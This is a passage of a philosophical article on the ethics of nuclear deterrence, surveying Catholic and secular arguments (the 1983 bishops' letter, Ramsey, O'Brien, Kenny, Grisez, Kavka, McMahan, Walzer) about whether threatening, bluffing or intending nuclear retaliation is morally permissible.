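The bishops urged NATO to move rapidly towards a policy of no first use while it developed an adequate alternative. They recognised that the possibility of escalation helped to deter a conventional attack, and that Western Europe would need time, and perhaps more money for conventional forces, to defend itself in another way. This position is awkward because, if no situation could justify first use, NATO was already planning to do wrong, and the bishops were giving it time to withdraw a threat that it must never carry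 out.

### Whether any use remains permissible

The bishops ruled out attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and any first use of nuclear weapons. They also ruled out a nuclear response whose destruction goes far beyond legitimate defence. They did not clearly rule out a small strike on an isolated military target in retaliation for an enemy's use of nuclear weapons.

They expressed "profound skepticism" about the moral acceptability of any use of nuclear weapons, which is weaker than prohibiting it. They came closer to a prohibition when they wrote that there was "no moral justification" for exposing humanity to the risks of crossing from conventional to nuclear war. But a state that retaliates against a nuclear attack is responding to an enemy who has already crossed that boundary.

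Commentators at the time saw little practical difference between this silence and a ban. Quinlan wrote that the bishops' condemnation of use seemed "virtually comprehensive" while they tolerated possession, the combination he thought incoherent. William V. O'Brien, in *Just-War Doctrine in a Nuclear Context* (1983), found that the second draft of the letter did not condemn nuclear weapons as evil in themselves but named no use in war that the bishops could approve. Another Catholic critique of that draft, Crisis Magazine's *Ethics and Nuclear Arms*, argued that some uses of strategic nuclear weapons were permissible and that Catholics were free to withhold their assent from some of the bishops' claims.

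Quinlan is right to say "virtually." The bishops wrote three drafts of the letter and could easily have added a sentence forbidding every use. Instead, they left open a narrow possibility of permissible use, but never described an attack that would qualify.

### O'Brien's defence of limited use

O'Brien, who taught at Georgetown University, thought that a state could use tactical nuclear weapons proportionately against tanks advancing through open country, or strategic ones against a missile base in the Siberian wilderness. He admitted that single examples do not settle much. The judgment also depends on how many such strikes a war would involve, their combined effects and whether they would lead to larger ones.

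O'Brien's main complaint was that church leaders weighed the harm of nuclear war without properly considering what it might prevent, and said very little about the threat of Soviet aggression or the regime a Soviet victory would impose. The Second World War did appalling harm, but few people think defeating Hitler was disproportionate. This is a fair criticism of the bishops' method, but it does less to justify a nuclear war, because O'Brien accepted that a nation willing to go down fighting has no right to endanger innocent third parties and the world itself.

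O'Brien also rejected the burden of proof the bishops wanted to impose. He argued that nuclear war would be evil in itself only if it inevitably escaped control, which nobody could prove. He therefore accepted a strong moral presumption against using nuclear weapons, but no absolute ban. He thought engineers might make command systems more robust, and that if an enemy's first strike wrecked them anyway, the enemy would bear more of the responsibility for the consequences. His only answer to an enemy who ignored the limits was the hope that self-interest would restrain it.

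O'Brien ultimately argued that the United States had to try to build forces it could use justly, because it needed a deterrent and threatening cities was immoral. This explains why someone would want nuclear war to be controllable, but it is not evidence that such a war can be controlled.

O'Brien disagreed with Ramsey about discrimination itself. He thought a literal ban on killing non-combatants would forbid almost any modern war fought near civilians. Double effect avoids that result, but he doubted that ordinary statesmen and commanders could accept that they did not "intend" the deaths of people they knew lived around a target. He therefore called discrimination "a relative prescription". In his view, attackers must concentrate on military objectives and minimise civilian harm, and proportionality determines whether they have done enough. A nuclear missile site might justify considerable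 civilian losses nearby, whereas the military targets in Dresden did not justify what the Allies did to the city in 1945.

Ramsey and O'Brien would judge many counterforce attacks similarly, since both would ask whether the civilian deaths were proportionate to the target. They differ most over cases in which killing civilians would itself bring a military advantage. Ramsey's rule forbids this whatever the advantage. O'Brien also condemned attacks on cities as such, but if proportionality sets the limits of discrimination, it seems that a desperate enough government could conclude that destroying a city was worth it. In *Noncombatant Immunity and Military Necessity* (1997), the army chaplain Jonathan Gibbs compared the two positions and concluded that they could not be combined, because Ramsey treated immunity as an inviolable duty and O'Brien thought other considerations could override it.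 Gibbs judged Ramsey's view more consistent with Christian ethics.

O'Brien ended up close to the bishops on the first use of nuclear weapons. He thought the odds were considerably against keeping a nuclear defence of Western Europe within just-war limits. He wanted NATO to reserve its nuclear threats for deterring nuclear attacks and to strengthen its conventional forces, even if the United States had to bring back the draft.

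### Smaller and more accurate weapons

Scott Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), argues that newer weapons have changed what planners owe to civilians. An early Polaris missile carried a massive thermonuclear warhead and, half the time, would have exploded more than a mile from its target. The United States now has far more accurate bombs, with yields that can be set as low as a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's. Under the "nuclear necessity principle", which Sagan proposed with Jeffrey Lewis, American planners should never assign a nuclear weapon to a target that a conventional one could destroy, and should otherwise choose the lowest yield possible. Planners who rely on additional civilian deaths to frighten an enemy cannot call those deaths collateral. The bishops had raised the main objection in 1983, when they warned that accurate weapons may kill fewer civilians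 in each explosion, but if they make escalation more likely, many "discriminating" weapons could together kill very large numbers. Sagan acknowledges that low-yield weapons might lower the threshold for nuclear use, and he doubts that a limited nuclear attack always calls for a nuclear response. In an Obama-era war game, Russia fired one nuclear missile at a NATO airbase in the Baltics. Some officials chose conventional retaliation against Russian forces, while others chose nuclear strikes on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the conventional response was better.

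## Asking whether it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do

A deterrent that works never destroys a city. Someone who accepts Anscombe's verdict that a countervalue attack is murder might therefore still defend a government that only threatens one, especially if the threat keeps the peace. Several Catholic writers in Britain thought that an argument about intentions ruled this defence out:

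1. It is wrong to kill the innocent intentionally.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it is wrong to do.
3. Nuclear deterrence involves a conditional intention to kill the innocent.
4. Nuclear deterrence is therefore wrong, even if nobody ever fires a weapon.

Premise 2 reflects an ordinary way of judging people. The theologian Richard McCormick, in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Problem of Intention*, gives the example of a man who says that he will commit adultery if the weather is too bad for tennis. Even if the weather is good and he plays tennis, he is morally already an adulterer. The argument does not depend on a prediction about war. If it is sound, a deterrent is wrong even if it keeps the peace for a century.

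### Stein's volume

Walter Stein edited *Nuclear Weapons and Christian Conscience* (1961), the book for which Anscombe wrote *War and Murder*. All five contributors were Catholic university teachers. Anthony Kenny, then a priest and later a prominent philosopher, summarised and criticised their case in a review, *Catholics against the Bomb* (1961).

Anscombe's essay supplied the first premise. Robert Markus then argued that nuclear warfare necessarily kills non-combatants indiscriminately, and that keeping the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent involves intending to use it murderously in certain circumstances. He concluded that a Christian in Britain must refuse military service and work for unilateral disarmament, withdrawal from NATO and non-violent resistance.

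The contributors answered the usual defences. Some Catholics argued that a state may own a hydrogen bomb because it could legitimately drop one on a fleet at sea. Stein and Markus thought the same reasoning would justify selling contraceptives because customers could melt them down into balls for their children. Others said that deterrence was a lesser evil than Communist rule. Stein and the philosopher Peter Geach replied that this confuses the evil people do with the evil they suffer. Losing political freedom is a terrible misfortune but not a sin, and nobody may commit murder to avoid it.

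Kenny welcomed the book but found some of the reasoning loose. Markus had held that anyone who takes part in a modern war is responsible for everything his side has not clearly and publicly ruled out in advance. On that principle, a man who swept mines throughout the Second World War was a party to the bombing of German civilians. Stein had also condemned the mere willingness to risk a war that could annihilate civilisation. Kenny pointed out that a ban based on risk is not absolute, because some risks are worth running, so an absolute ban has to rest on intention. An ambulance driver, for example, may properly drive at a speed that would be criminal in someone out for pleasure.

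In *The Council and the Bomb*, Stein (1965) later offered evidence that the intention existed. At the February 1962 trial of protesters who had invaded a nuclear base, one of the accused, Pat Pottle, asked a prosecution witness, Air Commodore Magill, whether he would press a button that he knew would annihilate millions of people. Magill answered, "If the circumstances demanded it, I would." Stein argued that anyone who wanted to explain this away had to suppose that Magill was lying under oath, spoke only for himself, or knew with complete certainty that the circumstances would never arise. He found none of these believable. One officer's answer would be weak evidence of what a whole alliance intended, but Stein could also quote Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, who said in 1962 that his country kept enough reserve power "to destroy an enemy society if driven to it".

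### Kenny, Finnis, Boyle and Grisez

Kenny (1985) argues in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a condition can make an intention permissible only if the act would be permissible once the condition was met. It is permissible to intend to imprison someone if a court convicts him, because imprisoning a convicted criminal is permissible, but not to intend to imprison him whatever happens. Nothing an enemy government does can make it permissible to massacre its civilians, so adding "if they attack us" does not make the intention innocent. A newsletter of the Fellowship of Catholic Scholars (1982) made the same point about the deterrent, arguing that the nation is already willing to kill and the condition only limits when it would act on that willingness.

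Kenny also had to show that a deterrent needs a murderous threat. He thought the strongest ethical defence of deterrence was the kind Quinlan gave, which relies on threatening a limited attack. Kenny doubted that such an attack would spare many people. In Operation Square Leg, a British government simulation of a Soviet attack, no bombs fell on inner London, but an estimated five million people in the London area would still have died within two months. He then asked why the Soviet government would not answer a limited attack by destroying Western cities. If it held back, it would be for fear of an all-out attack on its own people. The limited threat therefore seems to depend on an unlimited one that its defenders agree would be immoral to carry out.

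This is a good argument against anyone who expects the limited war to stay limited because both sides are afraid. It is weaker against someone who is willing to make only the limited threat and accept that the enemy may not hold back. Kenny thought attacking while accepting that risk would be reckless folly.

Kenny conceded that the leaders of a nuclear state might not definitely intend to retaliate and might only be keeping the option open. But he argued that if an act is absolutely wrong it is not an option, so being willing to do it is as wrong as intending to. In any case, the state's power to retaliate depends on everyone in the chain of command being willing to carry out a massacre if ordered. Kenny admired the military profession and found it "very horrible" that this willingness had become a mark of the good serviceman.

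*Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), by the Catholic philosophers John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, gives the fullest version of the argument. Tollefsen (2022) explains it in *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence*. If it is wrong to cheat in an exam, it is wrong to intend to cheat, even if the school then cancels the exam. A bank robber who intends to shoot any guard who appears already has a murderous intention, even if he sincerely hopes that none will. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez argued that American policy had the same structure. It aimed to prevent a Soviet attack by threatening unacceptable losses, ultimately including the loss of cities. They considered and rejected the possibility that the threat was a bluff, and concluded that the United States conditionally intended to kill non-combatants.

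Grisez had argued in 1982 that moving the aiming points would not change this. As McCormick reports, he thought that the deaths of millions of innocent people were essential to the deterrent even if planners aimed at something else, because those deaths were what the enemy was supposed to fear. His argument goes further than Anscombe's test, which depends on what an attacker makes the object of his attack. It applies to a government that relies on civilian deaths to frighten its enemy, but not to one that would be just as content with its deterrent if the enemy moved every missile base into a desert, away from civilians.

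### Which premise to deny

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that intentionally killing the innocent is wrong. *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan, 1985) mentions one apparent exception, Graham Leonard, then bishop of London, who seemed to think that even mass killing with nuclear weapons could be morally acceptable in a fallen world.

In *The American Hierarchy and Nuclear Weapons*, the Jesuit philosopher John Langan took his opponents to start from a related premise, that every use of nuclear weapons is wrong. He rejected it because one can imagine uses that meet the just-war criteria. McCormick replied that almost nobody thinks every conceivable use is wrong, and he asked how an abstract possibility could justify keeping an arsenal that has no relation to it. Langan's point does not count against premise 1 as stated here, which concerns killing the innocent rather than using a kind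 of weapon.

More people deny premise 3, that deterrence involves an intention to kill the innocent. Ramsey, Quinlan and O'Brien all wanted a deterrent that threatened only attacks they considered permissible. Another Jesuit, John Connery, argued that merely possessing the weapons deters enemies, and that a country can possess them without any express intention to use them. A government that is bluffing also lacks the intention, although the people who would carry out its orders may have it.

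The theologian David Hollenbach distinguished an intention to use nuclear weapons from an intention to deter their use, and thought the distinction allowed a carefully limited toleration of deterrence. McCormick answered that one intention may serve the other. A government that intends to retaliate in order to prevent a war has both intentions, and the good one does not remove the bad one. Hollenbach's distinction fails for the same reason as the defence of the pilot who regrets the deaths in a city because his aim is to end the war.

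This leaves premise 2. Lackey (1986) writes in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* that most American philosophers writing about deterrence followed Gregory Kavka in rejecting it.

### Kavka's special deterrent situation

Kavka's argument first appeared in an article in 1978. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, reprinted it with replies to his critics. He calls premise 2 the Wrongful Intentions Principle and tests it against what he calls a special deterrent situation. Someone is in this situation if he correctly and reasonably believes four things:

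- He will probably have to intend, conditionally, to harm innocent people if he is to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- This intention would very likely prevent the offence.
- The harms at stake are very large, and weighing them by their probabilities strongly favours having the intention.
- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the intention.

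A situation is not of this kind if a bluff would work just as well, so Kavka expected such situations to be rare. But strategists often wrote that nuclear deterrence requires a real intention to retaliate. If they were right, the superpowers may have been in such a situation.

He then assumed that people should do whatever prevents the most harm when enormous harm is at stake. He limited this to cases where failing to act would probably lead to serious injustice, and where acting brings at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent. He added the last limit so that someone who thinks killing the innocent is absolutely forbidden could still accept the assumption.

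It follows that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka explains this by distinguishing two kinds of effect. Most intentions matter mainly because they lead to the intended act, so it makes sense to judge them by that act. But an intention can also have "autonomous effects", which come from having it, whether or not the person acts on it. A deterrent intention has an enormous autonomous effect if it stops an attack. It is also unusual because its success removes the occasion for carrying it out.

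### A case with numbers

Lackey imagines a nation that would never strike first and that can cut the chance of a nuclear attack on itself from 90 per cent to 10 per cent by making sure that it would retaliate. He used these figures for an automatic retaliation machine, but they serve equally well for a nation that firmly intends to retaliate. Suppose that an attack would kill 50 million of its people, and that its retaliation would kill 50 million people in the attacking country. The expected deaths, meaning the deaths multiplied by their probability, are then:

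| | No intention to retaliate | Firm intention to retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack | 90% | 10% |
| Expected deaths in the defending nation | 45 million | 5 million |
| Expected deaths in the attacking country | 0 | 5 million |
| Total | 45 million | 10 million |

Forming the intention to retaliate reduces expected deaths by 35 million. But if the attack comes anyway, 50 million people are already dead, and retaliating would kill another 50 million without saving anyone. So anyone who forms the intention in order to minimise deaths has the same reason not to carry it out.

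The calculation leaves out who would be killed and the risk of committing mass murder. On the same figures, expected deaths from retaliation in the attacking country rise from zero to 5 million, including children and others with no say in their government's decisions. The defending nation's chance of committing mass murder rises from zero to 10 per cent. That is too high to count as the small risk that Kavka's assumption allows, so he would need a much more reliable deterrent to satisfy his own limit. Counting deaths alone is far more permissive, because with these death tolls it would favour forming the intention as long as the remaining chance of attack was below 45 per cent.

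### Judging acts and judging agents

If a good person knows that retaliating would be wrong, it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to do it. She can tell herself that she will retaliate, but when the time comes she will still judge that she should not. Kavka concluded that a fully rational and good agent cannot form the intention, even though forming it would be right. She would first have to make herself worse, for example by cultivating a desire for revenge that outweighs her concern for innocent people. It might therefore be right, in some situations, to corrupt oneself.

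These conclusions seem strange because people usually assume that right acts are the ones good people do. Kavka resolves this by judging acts and agents separately. An intention results from one act, forming it, and begins another, the act intended. Forming the intention may be right because of what it prevents, but the person who then holds it has a moral defect, since she is now willing to do something terrible. Kavka could therefore agree with Kenny that she has murder in her heart and still deny that she did wrong by forming the intention.

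The philosopher David Gauthier tried to avoid this split between intention and act. He argued, about rationality rather than morality, that if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it must also be rational to carry it out. The moral version of this view would permit retaliation. Kavka replied with an example in which a person will receive a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make him ill for a day. He has an excellent reason to form the intention, but once he has the money, he has no reason to drink the toxin. This seems right, and it is even harder to believe that a successful argument for threatening a city could become a reason to destroy it after the threat has failed.

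### Answers to Kavka

In *The Times* in 1983, before Kenny's book appeared, Clifford Longley described one answer, which he attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. The answer was that an intention might not be immoral if having it was the only sure way to prevent the circumstances in which it would be acted on. Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to act in circumstances that he is certain will never arise. He argued that there would be no intention to object to if deterrence were certain to work for ever, but that because it is not certain, the intention is real and immoral. Kenny thought this reply decisive.

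Lackey objected that people can form intentions for contingencies they believe will never arise. More importantly, Kavka's case requires only a good enough chance of success, not certainty. Butler's only reason for calling the intention wrong when success is uncertain is the principle in dispute.

The bank robber does not refute Kavka either, because the robber's threat prevents no great injustice. Kavka had already dealt with a similar example from the philosopher James Sterba, in which a gunman threatens to shoot his victim unless he hands over his money. Kavka changed the story so that the victim had stolen the money from the gunman, who needs it for an emergency operation to save his child's life. In this version, it is less clear that it would be wrong for the gunman to form the intention to kill. Most people would probably still feel that it would be wrong, but Sterba's original example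 does not settle the matter.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin made a better objection. He imagined two devices that could each turn back half of an enemy's missiles. One can only return them to their launch sites, while the other sends them to the enemy's cities to deter an attack. If the launch sites are near cities, both devices might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin thought only the first was permissible, because the second puts civilians at risk of death in order to deter their government.

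Kavka replied that the difference shows something about the values of the people who choose the devices, without showing that either acts wrongly. He compared them to someone who throws a stick of dynamite out of a window to save himself, although it may injure passers-by. But the comparison misses Dworkin's point, because the man would be just as safe if the street were empty. The device aimed at cities deters because people live in them, and it would deter much less if they left. This is the difference between the tactical bomber and the terror bomber, and it exists before anyone fires a weapon. Someone who thinks it matters in war has a reason to think it matters in deterrence too.

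Grisez would reject the calculation itself, because he denied that anyone can rationally weigh goods such as political freedom against lives. He thought that people who claim to be choosing the lesser evil have made their choice first and called it right afterwards. McCormick replied that just-war thinkers weigh such things whenever they judge proportionality. Grisez answered that proportionality amounts to the Golden Rule, so leaders may not do to an enemy's population what they would not want done to their own. McCormick asked why they would not want it done to them, if not because the harm would be out of proportion to the good. McCormick has the stronger argument here. In the example with numbers, a reader also hardly needs a theory of how to compare different goods, because both sides of the comparison are deaths.

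The remaining disagreement is about what an absolute prohibition forbids. Under Kavka's assumption, killing the innocent is absolutely forbidden, but the risk of someday doing it is something to weigh. Stein thought the ban applies to the will as well as the act. He accepted that murder accomplished differs from murder in one's heart, but said both are murderous. Lackey describes the choice as one between two ideals, that there be as few murders as possible and that each person not be a murderer. He complained that Kenny assumed the second without defending it. That is fair, but Kavka's assumption likewise presupposes much of the first.

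McMahan tried to move the argument away from intentions. If the ban on wrongful intentions is not absolute, he argued, then good enough consequences can outweigh it. If it is absolute, then keeping a successful deterrent is as wrong as using it, which he found absurd. The second half of this dilemma is weaker than the first because it assumes that all violations of absolute rules are equally wrong. Catholic moralists have long taught that lying is always wrong but that many lies are minor.

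He also imagined two small nuclear states with the same enemy. The leaders of Sinceria intend to retaliate if attacked. The leaders of Incertia have heard the argument from intention and have deliberately left their response undecided. Their enemy senses this and is more likely to attack them. If the chance of attack is 1 per cent for Sinceria and 10 per cent for Incertia, and Incertia's leaders would retaliate half the time, Incertia is five times as likely as Sinceria to carry out a massacre. Yet by the argument from intention, only Sinceria's leaders do wrong. Kenny could condemn both, because Incertia's leaders have kept the massacre as an option, but he would still have to say that Incertia's more dangerous policy is no worse than Sinceria's.

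McMahan proposed replacing premise 2 with the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that carries this risk. This principle still counts against deterrence, and it explains why the probability of a massacre matters. But as Kenny had noticed in 1961, a ban based on risk cannot be absolute. Whether it rules out a particular deterrent depends on how likely the deterrent is to fail and what would happen without it.

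### Where the American bishops stood

The American bishops accepted the first two premises but never clearly decided the third. In a 1976 pastoral letter they condemned both attacks on civilian populations and threats to carry them out. Cardinal John Krol repeated this to a Senate committee in 1979. According to McCormick, Krol treated the declared threat to use nuclear weapons as an intention to use them, but also assumed that a government could possess them without that intention.

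In paragraph 137 of *The Challenge of Peace*, the bishops asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do. McCormick notes that the earlier drafts, unlike the final version, discussed intention in connection with accepting deterrence. But the bishops kept one firm rule, in paragraph 178, that it is "not morally acceptable to intend to kill the innocent" even to deter a nuclear war. This rule is narrower than the 1976 statement, since a government that bluffs about destroying cities threatens to do so without intending it.

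Kavka thought the bishops had been inconsistent without noticing, by condemning nuclear use, approving of deterrence within limits and keeping the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He attributed this to their need to reach a consensus without contradicting the pope. His charge is a little hasty, because the United States may not have targeted Soviet civilians as such, as the White House had assured the bishops. If so, American policy might involve no intention to kill the innocent, and paragraph 178 would not condemn that policy.

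The assurance does not solve the problem, because the bishops also believed that the planned attacks would kill a disproportionate number of people. In their summary of the letter, they wrote that a strategy of deterrence may not include the intention to use nuclear weapons in a way that violates either discrimination or proportionality. McMahan points out that they therefore seem to have accepted both the principle about intentions and the fact that American leaders conditionally intended some wrongful attacks. Yet they refused to call for unilateral disarmament, and to defend that refusal they would have to show that a government may keep such a deterrent temporarily while it works to give it up.

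## Testing ways to deter without intending murder

The bishops' difficulty would disappear if a government could deter without intending murder. From 1963 Paul Ramsey looked for a way to do this in the writings that led up to *The Just War*. He accepted the argument from intention, and in a passage that Michael Walzer quotes in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he held that threatening a wrongful act is itself wrong if the threat is sincere. That left room for deterrence if the enemy feared something that nobody intended to do, or something that it was not wrong to intend.

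### Babies on the bumpers

Ramsey imagined a Labor Day weekend on which nobody died on American roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. No baby was harmed either. Ramsey still thought this was no way to regulate traffic, because it makes innocent lives the object of attack and uses them as a mere means of restraining drivers. He used the example to argue that success does not excuse deterrence that works by threatening cities.

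Walzer thought the image misleading because the babies would probably be traumatised for life, whereas people in Russian and American cities lead normal lives and hardly notice the threat to them. He also pointed out that deterrence depends on people who are ready to kill on purpose, while no driver sets out to kill a baby. He preferred to imagine a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. Even if the police never had to kill anyone, they would have committed themselves to murder. This comparison is better because it shows that the wrong lies in what the police are ready to do. Ramsey needed a deterrent that does not require anyone to be ready to murder.

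He proposed four things an enemy might fear, adding each in case the others proved too weak.

| What deters | What the enemy fears | What the deterring state intends |
|---|---|---|
| Counterforce threat | Losing its armies, bases and missiles | To attack those forces |
| Unavoidable civilian deaths | Losing much of its population in attacks on its forces | To attack the forces, foreseeing the deaths |
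| Ambiguity of the weapons | That the state will destroy cities in spite of its policy | To attack only military targets |
| Bluff | That the state is committed to destroying cities | To seem committed, but not to attack cities |

### Threatening the enemy's forces

Ramsey saw nothing wrong in what a government intends when it threatens only military targets, so long as its attacks would be proportionate. He would have allowed it to use nuclear weapons against invading armies, nuclear installations, conventional bases and isolated economic targets.

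This might not frighten an aggressor enough. A government that has already fired its missiles loses little if the reply hits empty silos. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny asked whether any use of nuclear weapons is both ethically justified and extensive enough to support the threat. He noted that defenders of deterrence do not claim that a few marginal uses would be enough.

Walzer also raised a dilemma about the size of the weapons. Very small ones do little that conventional explosives cannot do, so there is no reason to use them. Larger ones will destroy cities near their targets, and the enemy will then have to aim at a city to keep its own threats believable. This dilemma is slightly too simple, because Sagan's rule of preferring conventional weapons assumes that a few targets do need a nuclear one. But a threat to those few targets would be a modest deterrent, and Ramsey did not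 rest his case on it.

### Counting on deaths that nobody aims at

Ramsey's main answer was that a full counterforce war would kill enough civilians to deter any likely aggressor. The government would not aim at these civilians. It would only point out, truthfully, that they would die even if it fought justly.

Walzer replied that Ramsey relied too heavily on these deaths to call them unintended. Someone who bombs a dockyard for its ships would be glad to learn that nobody lives nearby, but a government that followed Ramsey's advice would not, because the prospect of a counterforce war would lose most of its power to deter if few civilians would die in it. Grisez, in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, objected on the same ground to a government that merely moves its aiming points, arguing that a person chooses any destruction his purpose depends on.

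Ramsey had already answered a similar charge from Robert Tucker, who held that an attacker intends all the deaths he foresees. According to Political Theology, Ramsey thought Tucker was confusing intentions with motives and with foreknowledge. Tucker inferred the attacker's intention from the devastation, whereas Ramsey thought one should start with the attacker's plan. On this view, officers who aim a missile at a base intend to destroy the base. If their government also hopes that the prospect of civilian deaths will keep the peace, that hope does not change what the officers are aiming at.

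This answer works for the attack itself. Once deterrence has failed, civilian deaths no longer serve any purpose, and the officers could sincerely wish the area were empty. But governments also make choices beforehand. Suppose engineers offer a more accurate missile with a smaller warhead, which would destroy the same bases and kill a tenth as many civilians. A government that wants only to destroy the bases has every reason to accept it. If a government refuses because it needs the extra deaths to frighten the enemy, it is using those deaths as a means.

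McMahan says that philosophers have no accepted test for which foreseen deaths count as intended. The choice between the two missiles at least offers a practical test, and technology has made it a choice governments can really face. As weapons become more accurate, a government that honestly tries to spare civilians can rely less on the prospect of collateral deaths to deter an attack.

Proportionality is a further problem, because a reckless enemy may be deterred only by the prospect of deaths far out of proportion to the value of any missile base. Ramsey replied that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". He meant that an attack must be proportionate to its target, but a threat must be proportionate to the peace it protects. Walzer allowed that this might be right, but thought it left no limit on how many deaths a government could threaten, as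 long as it aimed at something else.

A simpler objection follows from Ramsey's own principle. A disproportionate attack is wrong, so it is also wrong to threaten one and mean it. If the government does not mean the threat, it is bluffing about how far it would go.

The reply also fits badly with his appeal to love of neighbour, which, as Providence explains, also limits what a defender may do to the attacker. When he measured the threat against world peace, he gave nearly all the weight to the duty to protect people and very little to this limit.

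### Relying on what the weapons could do

Ramsey then considered an aggressor whom these losses would not stop, perhaps one who was threatening cities himself. He argued that the defender would not have to threaten cities in return, because nuclear weapons can destroy a city whatever their owner intends. A government may sincerely declare that it would strike only military forces, but its enemy can never be certain that it would keep its word in "the fury or the fog of war". Walzer quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie making the same point: "We do not need to threaten anything. Their being there is quite enough."

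One idea is that possessing nuclear weapons is enough to deter. It is attractive because the government plans only permissible attacks and tells the truth about them. The enemy is still deterred because it fears that the government's leaders will abandon their principles under pressure.

Critics replied that weapons do not deter unless somebody is willing to use them. *Nuclear Deterrence: Is the War-and-Peace Pastoral Inconsistent?* (McGray, 1985) collects several versions of this reply. The columnist Charles Krauthammer wrote that deterrence ends if one side renounces any intention of using its weapons. William O'Brien saw little deterrent value in weapons "lying about like so much hardware". He argued that weapons deter when they are deployed, ready and aimed at things the enemy cannot bear to lose, and that this readiness is inseparable from a credible intention to fire.

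McGray answered that an enemy can be deterred without being sure of retaliation. Soviet leaders might suspect that an American president would not retaliate, but attacking on that suspicion would risk their country, and the United States had many missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike. He also quoted John Langan, who thought a government "can and should be deterred" by the possibility that its adversary will act immorally.

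McGray and Langan seem right about what an enemy would fear, and NATO's experience offers some support. NATO had always kept its opponents guessing about when it would use nuclear weapons. O'Brien noted that this "creative ambiguity" made the Warsaw Pact plan for nuclear resistance and arrange its troops very differently. The example is imperfect, since NATO did plan to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, but it suggests that uncertainty can affect what an adversary does as well as what it says.

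The moral objection is harder to answer. Walzer granted that a person may innocently own a rifle that could kill bystanders. He thought the bomb was different because its makers designed it to kill whole populations and governments keep it because of the fear this causes. In his view, people are responsible for the threats they rely on, even if they never state them.

This argument is strongest against very large warheads, which are of little use except against cities. It is weaker against a government that keeps only the weapons it needs for attacks it could justly make, and that would not mind if its enemy believed its promises. Such a government would still benefit from the enemy's distrust, though it would not have arranged it. That benefit would, however, give it an awkward reason not to make its promises too convincing.

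Grisez accepted that a nation might deter in this way without a murderous intention, but thought it was too late for the United States to do so. He argued that after threatening massacre for decades, it could not withdraw the threat and keep the weapons, because the Soviet Union would expect the change of heart to be temporary and would be tempted to strike while it lasted. This is not very persuasive, because Soviet leaders who thought the Americans might return to their old policy would have good reason to fear that an attack would make them do so at once.

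### Bluffing

Ramsey's last proposal was meant to deter an aggressor reckless enough to ignore even this uncertainty. He distinguished appearing committed to exchanging attacks on cities from being committed to it, and wrote that "only the appearance should be cultivated". Walzer found him unusually reluctant to explain what this involved. Presumably leaders would hint at massive retaliation without planning or intending it.

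A bluffing leader does not have the conditional intention that Kenny and Grisez condemned, so Pruss (2025), in *Nuclear deterrence, part II*, treats him separately from a leader who is disposed to retaliate but expects never to have to. The bluffer deceives people, but that seems a minor fault compared with planning a massacre.

A bluff can fail because the enemy sees through it. Kavka gives the examples of a defender who is a poor liar and a group that must decide collectively. A democracy has both problems, since its officials and former officials like to talk. The American diplomat George Kennan said publicly in the 1970s that he would not want to retaliate against an attacker's cities, even if the attack had killed or injured millions of Americans. Walzer called this humane but thought someone who wants to keep the balance of terror should probably whisper it.

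The philosopher Douglas Lackey imagined a more thorough bluff. The United States builds silos, sends submarines to sea and says it will retaliate, but its highest officials have secretly had every warhead disarmed. McGray doubted this could work, since thousands of people maintain the weapons and some of them would notice. If the enemy found out, the country would be in more danger than if it had openly disarmed.

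Lackey's example would raise a moral problem even if the bluff were never discovered. The disarmed warheads could never kill anyone, but the crews would think they were real, and the bluff would depend on their being ready to fire them at cities. Kenny recognised this problem in a 1962 essay, which McGray quotes. A man who keeps a revolver locked in a drawer can privately resolve never to use it, but a nuclear deterrent depends on the whole chain of command, and in a democracy also on a parliament willing to sanction the order.

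The philosopher S. I. Benn suggested that leaders who keep a bluff secret must press morally reprehensible policies on colleagues and subordinates who do not know the threat is a bluff. Grisez thought it possible that President Reagan and a few advisers had already decided never to carry out the threat. He wrote that such a decision would be to their personal credit, but the public policy would still be a commitment to kill millions of innocent people, and everyone who willingly sustained it would share in the intention to kill them.

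### Why Ramsey withdrew the bluff

Ramsey gave up the bluff in "A Political Ethics Context for Strategic Thinking", his 1973 essay for a volume edited by Morton Kaplan. He had come to doubt that a government could deliberately keep its willingness to attack populations ambiguous without somebody really intending such attacks. He later explained that even if the president never intended to give the order, thousands of men in missile silos, aircraft and submarines would have to be willing to commit murder if it came. Ramsey held that nobody may tempt or enlist others to do such a thing.

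The leaders' innocence is therefore not enough to make the deterrent moral. A president can keep his own conscience clear by bluffing only if his subordinates don't know he is bluffing and are prepared to carry out the attack he has privately refused to make.

Whether the same objection defeats the argument from ambiguity depends on the crews' orders and training. If a government has told its crews that they may attack only military targets, and has trained them to do so, none of them needs to be willing to destroy a city, though the enemy may still fear that they would do it in a panic. But if the crews will carry out any properly authorised order, and the war plans include attacks on cities, the government is relying on their willingness to destroy cities, whatever it declares in public.

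Someone might try to solve the problem by replacing the crews with a machine. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis includes automatic retaliation, pretence and uncertainty among the ways to deter without a conditional intention. Walzer considered a computer that would release the missiles after any enemy attack, without anyone on the defending side deciding to. He thought the people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it would still be responsible for the retaliation, because they had planned it and intended it to happen under certain conditions. This seems right, because although the machine spares officers from having to be ready to destroy cities, the people who set it to do so have already made that choice.

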